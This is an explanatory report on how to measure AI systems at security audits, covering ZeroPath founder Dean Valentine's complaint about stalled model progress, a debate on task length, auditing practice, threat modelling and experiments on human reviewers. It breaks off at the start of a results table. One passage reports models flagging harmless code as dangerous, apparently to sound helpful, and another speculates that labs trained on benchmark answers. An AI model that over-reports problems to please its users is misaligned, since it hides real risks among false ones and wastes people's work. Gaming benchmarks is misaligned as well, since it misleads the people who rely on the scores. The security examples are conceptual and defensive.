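# Measuring AI on security audits: codebase review, threat modelling and the length of expert work

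## The question and the argument that raised it

In a security audit, someone who did not write a program's codebase reads and tests it for flaws that an attacker could use. The codebase is all of the program's source code, often hundreds of thousands of lines across thousands of files. The auditor produces a list of findings, each with a severity. In recent years several companies have tried to give this work to AI systems, and people who build and use those systems disagree about how well the systems perform and how to measure it.

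Much of the disagreement is about how long the work takes. In 2025 one participant argued that an audit takes an expert days, that AI works productively only for much shorter periods, and that a general solution was therefore a long way off. This argument combines several claims, some of which could be false while others are true. Separating them requires defining a few terms first.

### Vulnerabilities and the people who look for them

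A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what the software's owner never meant to allow, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on the company's server. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and even code that looks dangerous can be harmless if no attacker can get at it. Suppose a web shop looks up products by pasting a customer's search words straight into a command in SQL, a language many databases use. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a search may be able to retrieve the whole customer list. The same line is untidy but safe in a script that only the shop's accountant runs, always on the same fixed words, so nobody can tell from the line alone whether it is a vulnerability.

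Application security (AppSec) engineers secure the software a company ships. Penetration testers, or pentesters, attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Both are in short supply relative to the amount of code. Dicken (2026), a senior director at the software company GitLab, noted in conference slides that AppSec teams generally grow more slowly than engineering departments, and that reviews are only part of an AppSec team's job.

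### Models, agents and harnesses

The AI systems in question are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can read, write and explain code. A model takes in text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can attend to at once. A line of code is very roughly ten tokens, so a codebase of a million lines is around ten million tokens, far more than the models in common use in early 2025 could take in at once.

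An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools. It might search the code for a function, open the file that contains it, run the program, look at the output and choose what to do next. The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes scaffolding. It supplies the tools, splits up the work, stores notes and checks results. The notes matter because the model's context window fills up. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that its own bug-hunting agent filled the window after about an hour and then lost the bugs it had spent the session tracking down.

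A human or machine reviewer's performance can be measured by recall, the share of the known flaws that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that are real. If a codebase has 20 known flaws and a reviewer hands in 30 findings, of which 12 are real and among those 20, recall is 60% and precision is 40%. People often confuse the two. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarised, the speaker reported teams reaching a true-positive rate of 90%. This is a precision figure drawn from one team's experience, though it could easily be mistaken for recall, and it doesn't show how many flaws the team missed. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real codebase. Cloudflare could only compare its agent's runs with each other. A single run found about half of the bugs that several runs found between them, and tended to find the simpler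 ones.

Evaluators can get around the missing list by planting a flaw themselves. In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the organisers build a small system with a known weakness and hide a secret string, the flag, behind it. Whoever produces the string has solved the exercise, so marking requires no judgement. Unlike an auditor, the player knows from the start that there is something to find.

### Valentine's complaint

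In June 2024 Dean Valentine and three friends started ZeroPath, a company that uses AI to monitor large codebases for security problems. They hoped to replace a good part of what human pentesters do. By that autumn the company claimed that its tool had found critical "zero-days" in popular AI platforms and open-source projects, an announcement relayed by Slashdot's *Is AI-Driven 0-Day Detection Here?* A zero-day is a vulnerability that a hacker knows about and the software's maker does not, which leaves the maker zero days to prepare (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*). In March 2025 Valentine reported in *On Recent AI Model Progress* that new models had mostly stopped helping, even though his company relied on them (Valentine, 2025).

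Valentine says that Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet within ZeroPath's first three months. When ZeroPath swapped it in for OpenAI's GPT-4o in parts of its service, scores on the company's internal benchmark immediately began to approach the ceiling. The tool also made fewer basic mistakes, and it described flaws and estimated their severity better. The team then tried nearly every major release. Claude 3.6 brought a minor gain and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. None of the others made a significant difference to the benchmark scores or to the developers' ability to find new bugs. These included OpenAI's new reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The scanner kept improving over those months, but Valentine attributed that to ordinary engineering.

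Meanwhile the scores that AI companies published kept climbing. Valentine thought the public tests were missing the work. The ones that carried a "cybersecurity" label either asked questions about isolated blocks of code or were CTFs, in which the model got an explicit description of the challenge and access to a web application of under a thousand lines. He named three hard parts that neither kind of test touched:

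1. Navigating a real repository (the store that holds a codebase) too large for the context window.
2. Inferring the application's security model, meaning who may do what to which data.
3. Understanding the code deeply enough to see where that security model breaks.

The second part is the least obvious to an outsider. The talk that AI Engineer summarised used the example of a service that takes an order number and returns the order. Its code may do that without error, but the service has a serious vulnerability if any customer can enter any number and read a stranger's order. It may have none if only warehouse staff can reach it. Programmers often don't write down who should have access, so a reader has to work it out from the rest of the system. The third part is separate, because a reviewer may know that customers should see only their own orders and still miss the one forgotten route,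 out of several hundred, that skips the check.

Valentine offered three explanations for the gap between scores and usefulness. The first was that the AI companies might be cheating, with the test answers somewhere in their training data, which he guessed was partly true. The second was that the benchmarks might not track usefulness. He wrote that almost all of them resembled standardised exams made up of puzzles that a model could read and solve within a few hundred tokens. He planned to judge future progress mainly by how models handled long-running tasks.

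Valentine's last explanation came from ZeroPath's product. An AppSec engineer at a large corporation may already have more known security problems than anyone can fix, across thousands of product lines, and wants to hear only about flaws in live services, ideally ones that an attacker can reach from the internet. ZeroPath told the models this, but they followed the instruction only sporadically. Even with the full circumstances written out, nearly every public model would flag harmless SQL code like the accountant's script as dangerous. Valentine suspected that training had taught them to sound smart in conversation, where pointing out a possible problem is received better than saying the code looks fine. This is a nuisance in a chat, but the errors accumulate in a harness, where one model's output is the next one's input.

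Valentine's evidence is hard to check because he published no scores and nobody outside the company could inspect the benchmark. A reader pointed out that a benchmark one model has nearly saturated is poor at detecting further improvement. A harness tuned around one model may also favour that model over its successors. Valentine acknowledged in the discussion that ZeroPath had not tried GPT-4.5, which cost too much to deploy. He thought the trend levelled off below professional standard, but he had never hired pentesters to do the same tasks for comparison. In the finding's favour, it was awkward for him to publish, since customers might blame his team. A second practitioner in application security also reported the same pattern, though that person's team was still debating whether OpenAI's reasoning models were incapable or merely needed different prompts.

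The observation also applies only to the models of its time. When a reader asked much later whether things had changed since Claude Opus 4.5, the reply in the thread was "Completely different", with praise for the vulnerabilities the latest models were finding but, again, no numbers.

### The reply

Valentine republished the essay under a blunter title on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as "lc", and it spread. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, thought everyone should be sharing it, partly because its author was not a habitual sceptic. But Romero found the charge of cheating too strong without explicit evidence.

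Many LessWrong readers also focused on that charge. Byrnes, in *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, pointed to the search company Kagi, which keeps its test questions off the internet but ranks the models in much the same order as the public leaderboards do. If the models had merely memorised answers, the private ranking should look different. But Kagi's questions are short and self-contained, so the result also fits Valentine's suspicion about exam-like tests, the explanation Byrnes preferred. A Google DeepMind employee described several defences against test data leaking into training, but granted that some overfitting to well-known benchmarks was likely.

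Another reply, the source of the 2025 argument, set the question of honesty aside and looked at the task. The commenter agreed that models overfit to benchmarks and thought Valentine had jumped to cheating too quickly. Finding important flaws in a strange codebase is simply very hard, the commenter wrote, and on that ground weak results from the models of the day needed no scandal to explain them. With the steps numbered, the argument goes like this:

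1. An audit of an unfamiliar codebase, including a threat model (a statement of what the system must protect and from whom), takes an expert at least a few days. A typical AppSec engineer with years of experience would fail at it.
2. AI systems can work productively only for far shorter periods.
3. A task longer than that is out of reach without a very good harness to break it into pieces.

The commenter concludes that a completely general solution will not arrive until "well past AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The commenter seems to allow for big improvements short of a general solution, but the sentence is garbled, probably because it is missing a "not".

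The third premise is a reconstruction. What the commenter wrote is that "amazing scaffolding" would likely be necessary, along with training data that hardly exists, because security researchers rarely write down how they decide that one issue matters and another does not. The proposed harness would take the model through six steps:

- split the codebase into sections to understand;
- build a mental model of the codebase;
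- build a mental model of how its parts interact;
- document the assumptions;
- create a threat model;
- test each threat model for security issues.

There is no step for checking whether a finding is real, which ZeroPath's customers needed. By contrast, Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* puts verification and triage (sorting findings by urgency) between finding a flaw and fixing it.

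The list is also in tension with the argument it belongs to. If a harness can divide days of work into pieces short enough for a model, the total length is no longer the obstacle, and the difficulty lies in whatever steps can't be divided. The interaction step is the most likely of these, since a flaw that arises between two sections may not be visible in either one alone.

"Work productively" needs to be defined before anyone can test the argument. It could refer to running time, the clock time an agent spends on an attempt, or to the length of task the agent can finish. Researchers measure that length by the hours a skilled human would need and call it a time horizon. An agent can run all night on a job that a person finishes in twenty minutes. Another reader made a similar argument using the second meaning, saying that results from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the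 length of task they can complete, suggested the models of the time would do badly at Valentine's three hard parts. Valentine had argued that METR's tasks were skewed towards those where long-term memory matters little. If so, the time horizon on an audit would be even shorter.

The other phrase is "well past AGI". Some human experts can already audit an unfamiliar codebase, so a system that matched experts in every field could do it as soon as it existed. The conclusion makes sense only if AGI means something closer to an ordinary person's ability, or if a "completely general solution" means outperforming experts. It also depends on how fast the limit in premise 2 moves, which the commenter did not address. As it stands, the argument explains a bad result in 2025 better than it supports a forecast.

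The premises need different kinds of evidence. Evidence on premise 1 comes from human practice. "What an expert does when auditing an unfamiliar codebase" and "Threat models and how to judge one" describe the work, and "How long an audit takes" gives the recorded hours. Premise 2 depends on measured task lengths, which "What a time horizon measures and where it stands" covers in general and "Time horizons on security tasks" covers for security. "Which findings count" discusses what "important" means, which has to be settled before we can say whether an expert or a machine has succeeded. The evidence on premise 3 is in "Tests of AI on whole codebases and live systems" and "Whether an audit is one long task or many short ones". "What the evidence supports" assesses the conclusion.

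## What an expert does when auditing an unfamiliar codebase

A large codebase is too long to read in full, so much of an auditor's skill lies in choosing what to read. *The Augmented Auditor* (Tellier and Vincent, 2026), a set of slides from the security firm Synacktiv, breaks the work into six steps so that an AI agent can follow them. The auditor prepares the software, maps it, finds where outside input enters, lists the operations that could do damage, traces how requests travel, and then checks the suspicious paths one at a time. The auditor also has to agree a scope with the client beforehand, and rate and report the findings afterwards.

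### The audit, step by step

The scope sets which code the auditor will examine and which attackers to consider. In *Needle in the haystack*, the vulnerability researcher devansh recommends naming the attacker specifically, such as a stranger with no account, a user with an ordinary account, or a customer trying to get another customer's data. This takes some knowledge of the client's business. A scope is too narrow if it omits something that the code under review depends on. If a client asks for a review of its web shop but not of the separate service that checks passwords, the auditor may report no problems and miss a flaw in that service that lets anyone log in. These decisions go into the threat model, which the next section covers.

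Next the auditor gets the software running. Synacktiv installs it, collects the code and filters out known libraries, which leaves more time for the client's own code. This step requires practical knowledge of build tools and servers more than knowledge of security. Some code will not build or start, and without a working copy the auditor can only argue that a flaw is real, not demonstrate it. Synacktiv's automated version of the method skips the demonstration when this happens.

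To map a codebase, the auditor works out what its components are and which of them an outsider can reach (the attack surface). This requires knowing how common frameworks connect a program's parts, since the program may have no single list of the web addresses it responds to. The main danger is leaving out a component, because nobody will then examine it. Tellier and Vincent include a separate check for gaps in the map.

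Entry points are the places where outside input comes in. devansh lists web routes, calls from other services, queued messages, command-line commands and scheduled jobs. Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because no outsider calls them directly, but a job that runs at night may open a file that a customer uploaded in the afternoon.

The auditor also lists the operations that become dangerous when an attacker controls their input, such as running a command or opening a file. Security people call these operations sinks and the entry points sources. Auditors rely largely on memory to recognise sinks, but there are too many to remember. Tellier and Vincent give the example of deserialisation, which turns stored data back into live objects and can let an attacker's data run code. They list two functions in standard Java, then add functions from other Java libraries, other data formats and other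 languages, and the list is still incomplete. An auditor who has never seen a library may not recognise its dangerous function, so Synacktiv records each one in a file that its tools use on every later audit.

Then the auditor follows requests through the routing, the login checks and the filters. In an example from the slides, a value from a web request passes through six points in two files and ends up in a command that the server runs, without being rejected or cleaned. A single effective filter would have made the path harmless. The auditor therefore has to know what each filter actually does, and can miss a vulnerability by assuming that a check exists in code they haven't read.

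Some serious flaws involve no dangerous operation, so the auditor needs a hypothesis to find them. devansh, who has language models read the code, based one on the published flaws in Parse Server, an open-source framework for the server side of apps. Many of those flaws had been incomplete permission checks. Parse Server also has a special key that is documented as letting its holder read everything and change nothing, so devansh told the model to look for places where this might not hold. Several routines checked whether the caller held a master key but not whether that key was read-only. This omission caused three vulnerabilities.

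Finding these vulnerabilities required knowing what the software was supposed to guarantee and how it had failed before. When devansh told a model to find all the vulnerabilities in a codebase, it returned a long list of textbook flaws, many in code that no attacker could reach. A person working from a checklist can also report flaws like these.

An auditor needs to test each hypothesis. ElysiaJS, another of devansh's targets, is a web framework that signs its cookies (small pieces of data that a browser stores for a website) so that users can't alter them. It accepts signatures from several keys while a site is replacing an old one, so an auditor would want to know what happens when a signature matches none of them. The code tracked whether the signature had passed in a variable that started as true instead of false, so with several keys in use the check could never fail. An auditor can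 confirm a flaw like this by sending a forged cookie to a local copy. A test can mislead if the local copy differs from the live system, or if the auditor takes a crash for a vulnerability without showing that an attacker could exploit it.

Rating a finding's severity depends on facts that may not be in the code. Okta, which sells login and identity software, scanned its own products with AI models. Guillardoy and Nickels report in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* that the models regularly overstated how serious a finding was, for example by treating code as internet-facing when Okta had not configured it that way. A human auditor who has only the repository could easily make the same mistake. The auditor then has to write a report that lets the client's developers reproduce the flaw and see why it matters. Okta's engineers spent many weeks sorting, reproducing and reporting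 the models' findings.

The steps are less orderly in practice than they look here. In Synacktiv's last step, auditors use what they learn from each false alarm in the next round. The process is probably not unique to Synacktiv, since Votipka and colleagues (2018) found much the same one among testers, who examine software before release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards. Both groups gather information, study the program, analyse the attack surface, explore it, recognise a vulnerability and report it. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues) builds on that process and describes people going back and forth between studying the program and studying its attack surface whenever they hit an obstacle.

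### Related kinds of security work

Several other activities also find vulnerabilities, and people often cite results from one as though they applied to another.

Automated static analysis examines code without running it. CodeQL, the tool Synacktiv uses, turns source code into a database that an auditor can query. Tellier and Vincent compare it with a plain text search for a function that runs commands. The text search returns the one real call, plus a comment and a log message that mention the function, while CodeQL returns only the call. CodeQL can also follow data from source to sink across many functions, and it gives the same answer every time. But it may produce hundreds of paths that somebody has to sort by hand, and it will never report a flaw that has no path from a source to a sink. Parse Server's missing read-only check, for example, is hard to express as such a path.

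Fuzzing runs a program on enormous numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. A person first has to write a small driver that feeds the inputs to the right part of the program. Fuzzing is good at finding errors in how a program handles memory. It would miss the flaw in the web shop that shows strangers each other's orders, because that flaw doesn't cause a crash.

Nosco and colleagues used fuzzing to test how much the choice of target matters. Twelve staff of US Cyber Command, in two teams of six, searched software from OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Each team spent four working days studying two programs in depth. For another four, it could pick from about 1,000 packages and was told to give up quickly on any that proved difficult. The researchers then ran the teams' fuzzing drivers three times. Those from the deep searches found 2 to 4 distinct bugs per run, and those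 from the broad searches found 23 to 49. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since a thousand packages contain more bugs than two do, and the two were harder than average. They also counted crashes, which may not be vulnerabilities. Still, an auditor always works under the conditions of the deep search, because the client chooses the program and the auditor can't swap it for an easier one.

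Companies with bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws, usually more for worse flaws. Bounty hunters can move between companies and stop after one good find, and they don't have to account for the parts they didn't examine. Earning many bounties is evidence that a hunter can find flaws somewhere, which is easier than finding the important flaws in a given codebase.

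Penetration testers attack a running system, often without seeing its source. They see the real configuration, which would have answered Okta's question about internet exposure at once, but they miss code that their attacks never trigger. The interviews in *Understanding Hackers’ Work* (2023) cover how these testers choose targets and attacks and deal with uncertainty. Finifter and Wagner combined the two approaches in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, searching nine versions of the same web application both by reading the source and with an automated tool that attacked each version from outside.

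In everyday code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the codebase. The reviewer usually knows the software and sees only the lines that changed. Reviewers raise security among many other concerns. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and found security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects. Projects that require review still release software with many vulnerabilities, which led Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) to study Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

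### Experiments on human reviewers

According to the 2025 argument, a typical AppSec engineer with years of experience would fail at auditing an unfamiliar codebase. Experiments on reviewers suggest that even a small part of the job is hard.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more false vulnerabilities also tended to report more real ones, which suggests that some developers were more willing to flag possible problems. This willingness increases recall but may reduce precision.

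Researchers later ran experiments on why reviewers miss flaws. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them working developers, a change of about 140 lines to review in a program that manages employees' holidays. They didn't mention security. One version contained an SQL injection, the same flaw as in the web shop's product search, and 52 of the 80 people who got it found the flaw. The other version let employees buy a negative number of holiday days, for which the program would pay them. Only 14 of 66 people caught this, although the error takes no specialist knowledge to understand. It seems that more people found the SQL injection because it follows a well-known pattern, which the holiday flaw doesn't. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Of the 80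 people across both groups who had missed their flaw the first time, 60 still didn't find it.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to ask for a security review from the start. Their 150 participants read 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code could write private user data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm. The researchers explicitly asked some participants to look for security problems and gave others no special instructions.

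| Instruction | Found the leak to the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Adding a 22-item checklist made no significant further difference, and neither did a list the researchers had cut to seven items to fit this change. They say the one-sentence instruction made detection eight times more probable, but eight is the odds ratio. Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, which is still a very large effect.

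The reasons participants gave also come up in the audit steps. One who overlooked the algorithm thought another part of the software might configure it. Another assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". Auditors carry out that assessment, so it is fairer to compare them with the participants who knew they were looking for security problems. About half of those participants missed each flaw.

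These results support a weaker claim than the one in the 2025 argument. A typical developer will miss important flaws even in a page or two of code, with nothing to build, map or navigate, and is unlikely to do better on a million lines. But few of the participants were security engineers. Most in the two later experiments were volunteers recruited online, and the reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. In the holiday experiment, only 76 of the 146 found an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted to check how seriously people took the task. Professionals with a client and a deadline would presumably try harder.

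The only direct evidence on security engineers comes from two people. While designing the password experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the code to two security engineers, with five and two years of professional experience, and each found both flaws. Two people reading 160 lines is too little evidence to show how AppSec engineers would do on a full audit, but it is a reason not to extrapolate to them from developers.

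The claim also depends on what "fail" means. If missing any flaw counts as failure, nearly every auditor fails, probably including the best experts. But the experiments did not test the claim if failing means submitting a report that omits the most important flaws.

### What experts have that others lack

Some of the difference comes from knowing about particular flaws. Only one person spotted the leak to the log without a security prompt, and they worked at a bank that sent staff warning emails about sensitive information in logs. The most common explanation for missing the outdated algorithm without a prompt was lack of knowledge or experience. Since checklists added so little, recognising a flaw in real code seems to take more than seeing it named on a list.

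Experts also jump between regions of code, following the program's logic and their own changing hypotheses, while novices tend to read it in order. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) reports this as a consistent finding in its summary of eye-tracking studies of programmers. Those studies concern code reading in general, but the habit fits an auditor's need to trace a request across many files.

Bug finders also differ in what they can do when their tools stop working. Nosco and colleagues divide them into apprentices, who can run existing tools; journeymen, who can alter a program so that the tools work on it; and masters, who can build new tools. An apprentice whose target won't build has to move on to another. The study's participants, most of them fairly new to the work, took skill tests before, between and after the two searches. Their scores showed no statistically significant improvement,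 although the result only just missed the researchers' threshold and the sample of twelve was small.

An auditor also needs to know the codebase itself. Okta's engineers knew which parts of their products handled complicated logins or cryptography, and Guillardoy and Nickels report that AI agents directed to these areas produced findings that unguided agents might have missed. Even an expert auditor from outside starts without this knowledge and has to acquire it during the audit, which is one reason the work takes days.

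There is much less evidence on how far experts differ from one another. Results from the developers hired in 2013 suggest that years of experience are a poor guide to performance. Braz and colleagues found that how often people reviewed code was related to whether they caught the flaw, so regular practice may matter more than seniority. None of these experiments gave several experienced auditors the same large codebase and compared their findings. The study that compared AI agents with professional penetration testers, described in "Tests of AI on whole codebases and live systems", did have several professionals work on the same target.

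## Threat models and how to judge one

A threat model is a statement of what a system must protect, from which attackers, across which boundaries and under which assumptions. It may be a few sentences or a long document with diagrams. Without one, an auditor can still spot odd-looking code but can't tell how much of it matters.

### The parts of a threat model

A hypothetical company runs a file-sharing service for a few hundred other companies. The customers' employees upload files and share them with colleagues. When something breaks, they write to the provider's support staff, who can open any customer's file.

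The threat model starts with the assets, which are the things worth protecting. Here these are mainly the customers' files. File names are assets too, since a folder called "Redundancies, March" reveals layoffs even to someone who hasn't opened it.

The easiest way to describe attackers is by what they can already do. A stranger on the internet has no account. An employee of one customer has a valid login and may want to read a competitor's files. A support worker can open everything, and so can anyone who steals their password.

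The entry points are the upload form, the download address, the sharing links, the support console and a nightly job that opens each new file to draw a preview. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. One lies between the customer's browser and the web server. Another lies between an uploaded file and the preview job, because the job has access to every customer's files and opens whatever a customer sends. The boundary between one customer and the next is harder to see, because all the files sit in one store and only checks in the code keep them apart.

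Finally, the model needs assumptions, which are the things its author takes for granted. The provider might assume that its cloud host is honest and that its login service identifies people correctly. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system. The modellers used them for many purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further analysis. This saves a lot of work, but a false assumption can hide a whole group of threats. If the provider assumes that each support worker has their own login when in fact they share one password, nobody will look into what a former employee could still do.

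### Four questions, a diagram and six kinds of threat

Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard book on threat modelling, reduces it to four questions. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) lists them as: What are we building? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good enough job? An auditor spends most of the time on the first two. The owner decides much of the third, since only the owner can remove the support staff's access or accept the risk.

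People often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and outside systems that use the software, the processes that handle data, and the stores that keep it, with arrows for the data moving between them. Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries. In the file service, one arrow runs from the customer's browser across a boundary to the web server, and another runs from the web server to the file store. The support console has its own arrow to the same store, so a reviewer who checks only the web server will miss a second way in.

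For the second question, Microsoft developed STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials make up the name.

| Category | Meaning | In the file service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger logs in to the support console with a stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A customer overwrites a file in another company's folder |
| Repudiation | Acting in a way one can later deny | A support worker opens a file and no log records it |
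| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Someone guesses a sharing link and reads a stranger's contract |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A specially made file sends the preview job into an endless loop |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A customer alters a request and becomes a support worker |

The analyst goes through the diagram and asks which of the six threats could occur at each part. With eight arrows, that makes 48 questions. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and the free OWASP Threat Dragon can do some of this work. The user draws the diagram and the tool applies a library of rules to list possible threats, but somebody still has to decide which are plausible.

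The newsletter tl;dr sec describes TRAIL, a threat-modelling method that the audit firm Trail of Bits built partly from an existing Mozilla method. Its users study the connections between components to find design weaknesses that a search for individual vulnerabilities could miss.

### One line of code under different models

Suppose the file service decides who may open a file like this:

```
def open_file(user, file):
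    if user.company == file.company or user.is_support:
        return file.contents
    raise Forbidden
```

If the provider tells its customers that support staff may open their files to fix problems, and it trusts those staff, this code does what it should. An auditor who reported `or user.is_support` as a vulnerability would then be wasting the client's time.

Now suppose the provider sells to law firms and promises that nobody outside a firm can read its files unless the firm agrees to a particular request. The same condition is now a serious flaw, because any support worker, or anyone with a support worker's password, can read every client's papers. If the provider instead allows staff to open files as long as the service records each access, the flaw is the missing log entry. The first half of the condition also lets every employee read every file their own company has stored, an assumption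 that may be wrong if the personnel department uses the service.

Real projects draw these lines in different places. Nesbitt (2026), in *not a security issue*, describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. One scanner found that a part of curl could call itself without limit, and built a 150,000-line configuration file that made the program crash. It filed this as an ordinary bug because curl's written policy excludes attacks that need control of the user's configuration or command line. The curl maintainers reason that someone who can make you run a crafted curl command could just as well make you run a command that deletes your files.

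The threat model for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, treats the operating system and the developer's own code as trusted, but not data arriving from the network. Chrome's developers exclude attackers who are at the machine and can already run programs as the user, because a browser can't defend itself against the operating system underneath. Like the provider's decision to trust its support staff, these exclusions establish in advance that some real bugs don't count as vulnerabilities.

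### Working out a model nobody wrote down

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) describes threat modelling as a way to identify threats from an abstract picture of a system's design. Ideally a team does this before or while it builds the software. An auditor usually arrives when the code is finished and may have to draw that picture from the code.

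Some projects publish a threat model. Nesbitt collected about five hundred repositories that have a threat-model file, under many different names and sometimes several folders deep. But a surprising share of widely used projects lack even a `SECURITY.md`, the usual file for telling people how to report a vulnerability. Maintainers often start a threat model by listing the reports they are tired of receiving, and write down the reasoning later, if at all.

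In the file service, the auditor would have to piece together the rule about support staff from several places. Somebody deliberately built a support console, which suggests that access is intended. An automated test might confirm that support workers can open any file, while the contract with the law firms might forbid it. The code and the test show what the programmers meant, and the contract shows what the company promised. The auditor has to ask which of them is wrong, because reading more of the code won't settle it.

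A mismatch between documentation and behaviour isn't always a security problem either. Nesbitt's test is whether the documented behaviour was a security guarantee that somebody relied on. A function documented as making text safe to display on a web page has a vulnerability if it fails to do so, whereas returning an error in a different form from the one in the manual is an ordinary bug.

Auditors can also infer a threat model from a product's purpose. devansh did this with two tools, harden-runner and BullFrog, that are supposed to stop code on a build server from sending data out without permission. In both threat models, an attacker already runs code on the server and tries to get data past the controls. The likely weak points differed because the tools work differently. harden-runner watches the requests that programs make to the operating system, and it missed some of those that send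 data. BullFrog filters network traffic by address, so once it allowed one website, it also allowed any other website at the same address.

The German audit firm SRLabs expects this inference to get harder as AI writes more of the code. The firm observes in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* that such code tends to look plausible line by line but often comes without a human explanation of its purpose. Reviewers then spend their time reconstructing what a change should do before they can judge whether it is safe. SRLabs advises clients to keep humans responsible for threat models and to use AI for listing and mapping.

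### Why threat models are hard to score

Two competent analysts can write different threat models of the same system, and both can be good. They may disagree about which attackers are realistic, or one may write as a single threat what the other splits into several. For example, one analyst of the file service writes "an employee of one customer reads another customer's files", while a second writes four threats, one each for the download address, the sharing links, the previews and the search box. With the second list as the reference, the first analyst's recall is 100% if the grader counts the broad threat as covering all four, and 25% if the grader counts it as covering only one. Precision is also hard to judge, because a threat missing from the reference may be wrong or may be one that the reference's writers overlooked.

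The most common way to judge a threat model is to compare it with an expert's list of threats. Once the list exists, the comparison is easy to repeat, and everyone is scored against the same list. But valid threats that the expert missed earn no credit, and the score also depends on how finely the expert happened to divide the threats.

In blind grading, experts judge each threat model without knowing who or what wrote it. They can credit a good threat that nobody had listed, but length and polish can sway them, and they may disagree with each other. Some evidence on agreement comes from a related field, the security of code that sets up servers and networks. For *Compared to What?* (2026), three practising engineers rated a sample of scenarios without seeing one another's scores, and they disagreed enough to limit how far the study relies on its other grader, a language model. The study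 also shows how easily a test can give away the answer. Lokesh Chauhan, who independently reproduced the results, found that most of the prompts specified the security state the code should have, although the paper's first version had said otherwise.

An auditor's client mostly cares about a third measure, whether the threat model helps reviewers find real flaws. To test it, researchers would give the same reviewer the same code and the same amount of time, with and without a threat model, and compare the findings confirmed as real. This is expensive, and it can underrate a good threat model, because the threats may be realistic even if the code is sound. The test can also become circular if the threat model decides which findings count as important, because one that assumes everybody is trustworthy will never appear to miss anything. The maintainers, or someone else outside the experiment,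 would need to judge the findings.

### Studies of people

The best-known academic study of STRIDE is *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. They noted that, despite the technique's popularity, nobody had yet quantified how much effort it takes or how well it works. They had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) lists the study's measures as productivity, precision and recall.

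Scandariato and colleagues measured productivity as the number of valid threats per hour. This measure has the same weakness as a recall score based on an expert's list. An analyst who divides one threat into four looks four times as productive, though the provider learns little more about its service. The participants were students, so the study is better evidence of how well people learn STRIDE than of what experienced auditors can do with it.

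A count of threats also gives a glitch in the previews the same weight as a leak of every customer's files. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study that took priority into account when comparing a "risk-first" technique with a "risk-last" one. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats, worked out detailed attacks and discussed whether each was feasible. The risk-last participants found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early.

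Tuma and colleagues nevertheless found no difference in how productively or how soon the participants discovered high-priority threats. The risk-first participants probably found more because they worked for longer. In a comparison between a person and a machine, the total number of threats found favours whichever spends more time, while the rate per hour may favour whichever stops after the easy threats. For an audit that must find the important flaws in a given codebase, the number of serious threats missed seems a more useful measure than either.

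### Tests of language models

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed experiment on AI threat modelling. It uses 100 scenarios on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, ranging from simple web applications to systems spread over several regions. A security engineer designed each system with help from a language model, and a software engineer reviewed the design. Two security engineers then wrote a threat model for the system together. A language model turned the design into infrastructure code, which sets up servers, storage and networks, and the team deployed the code to check that it ran.

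The whole effort took more than 2,500 hours of expert time, or about 25 hours a scenario. Those hours cover the design, code and testing as well as the threat model, so they don't measure how long threat modelling alone takes.

The researchers gave six language models the infrastructure code and asked for a threat model. In some runs they added the code for an architecture diagram, in some they added three worked examples, and in some both. They scored each answer by recall against the engineers' threat model, separately for several standard ways of labelling threats. These are the results for two of the models when they had both the diagram code and the examples:

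| What the answer had to match | Labels available | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
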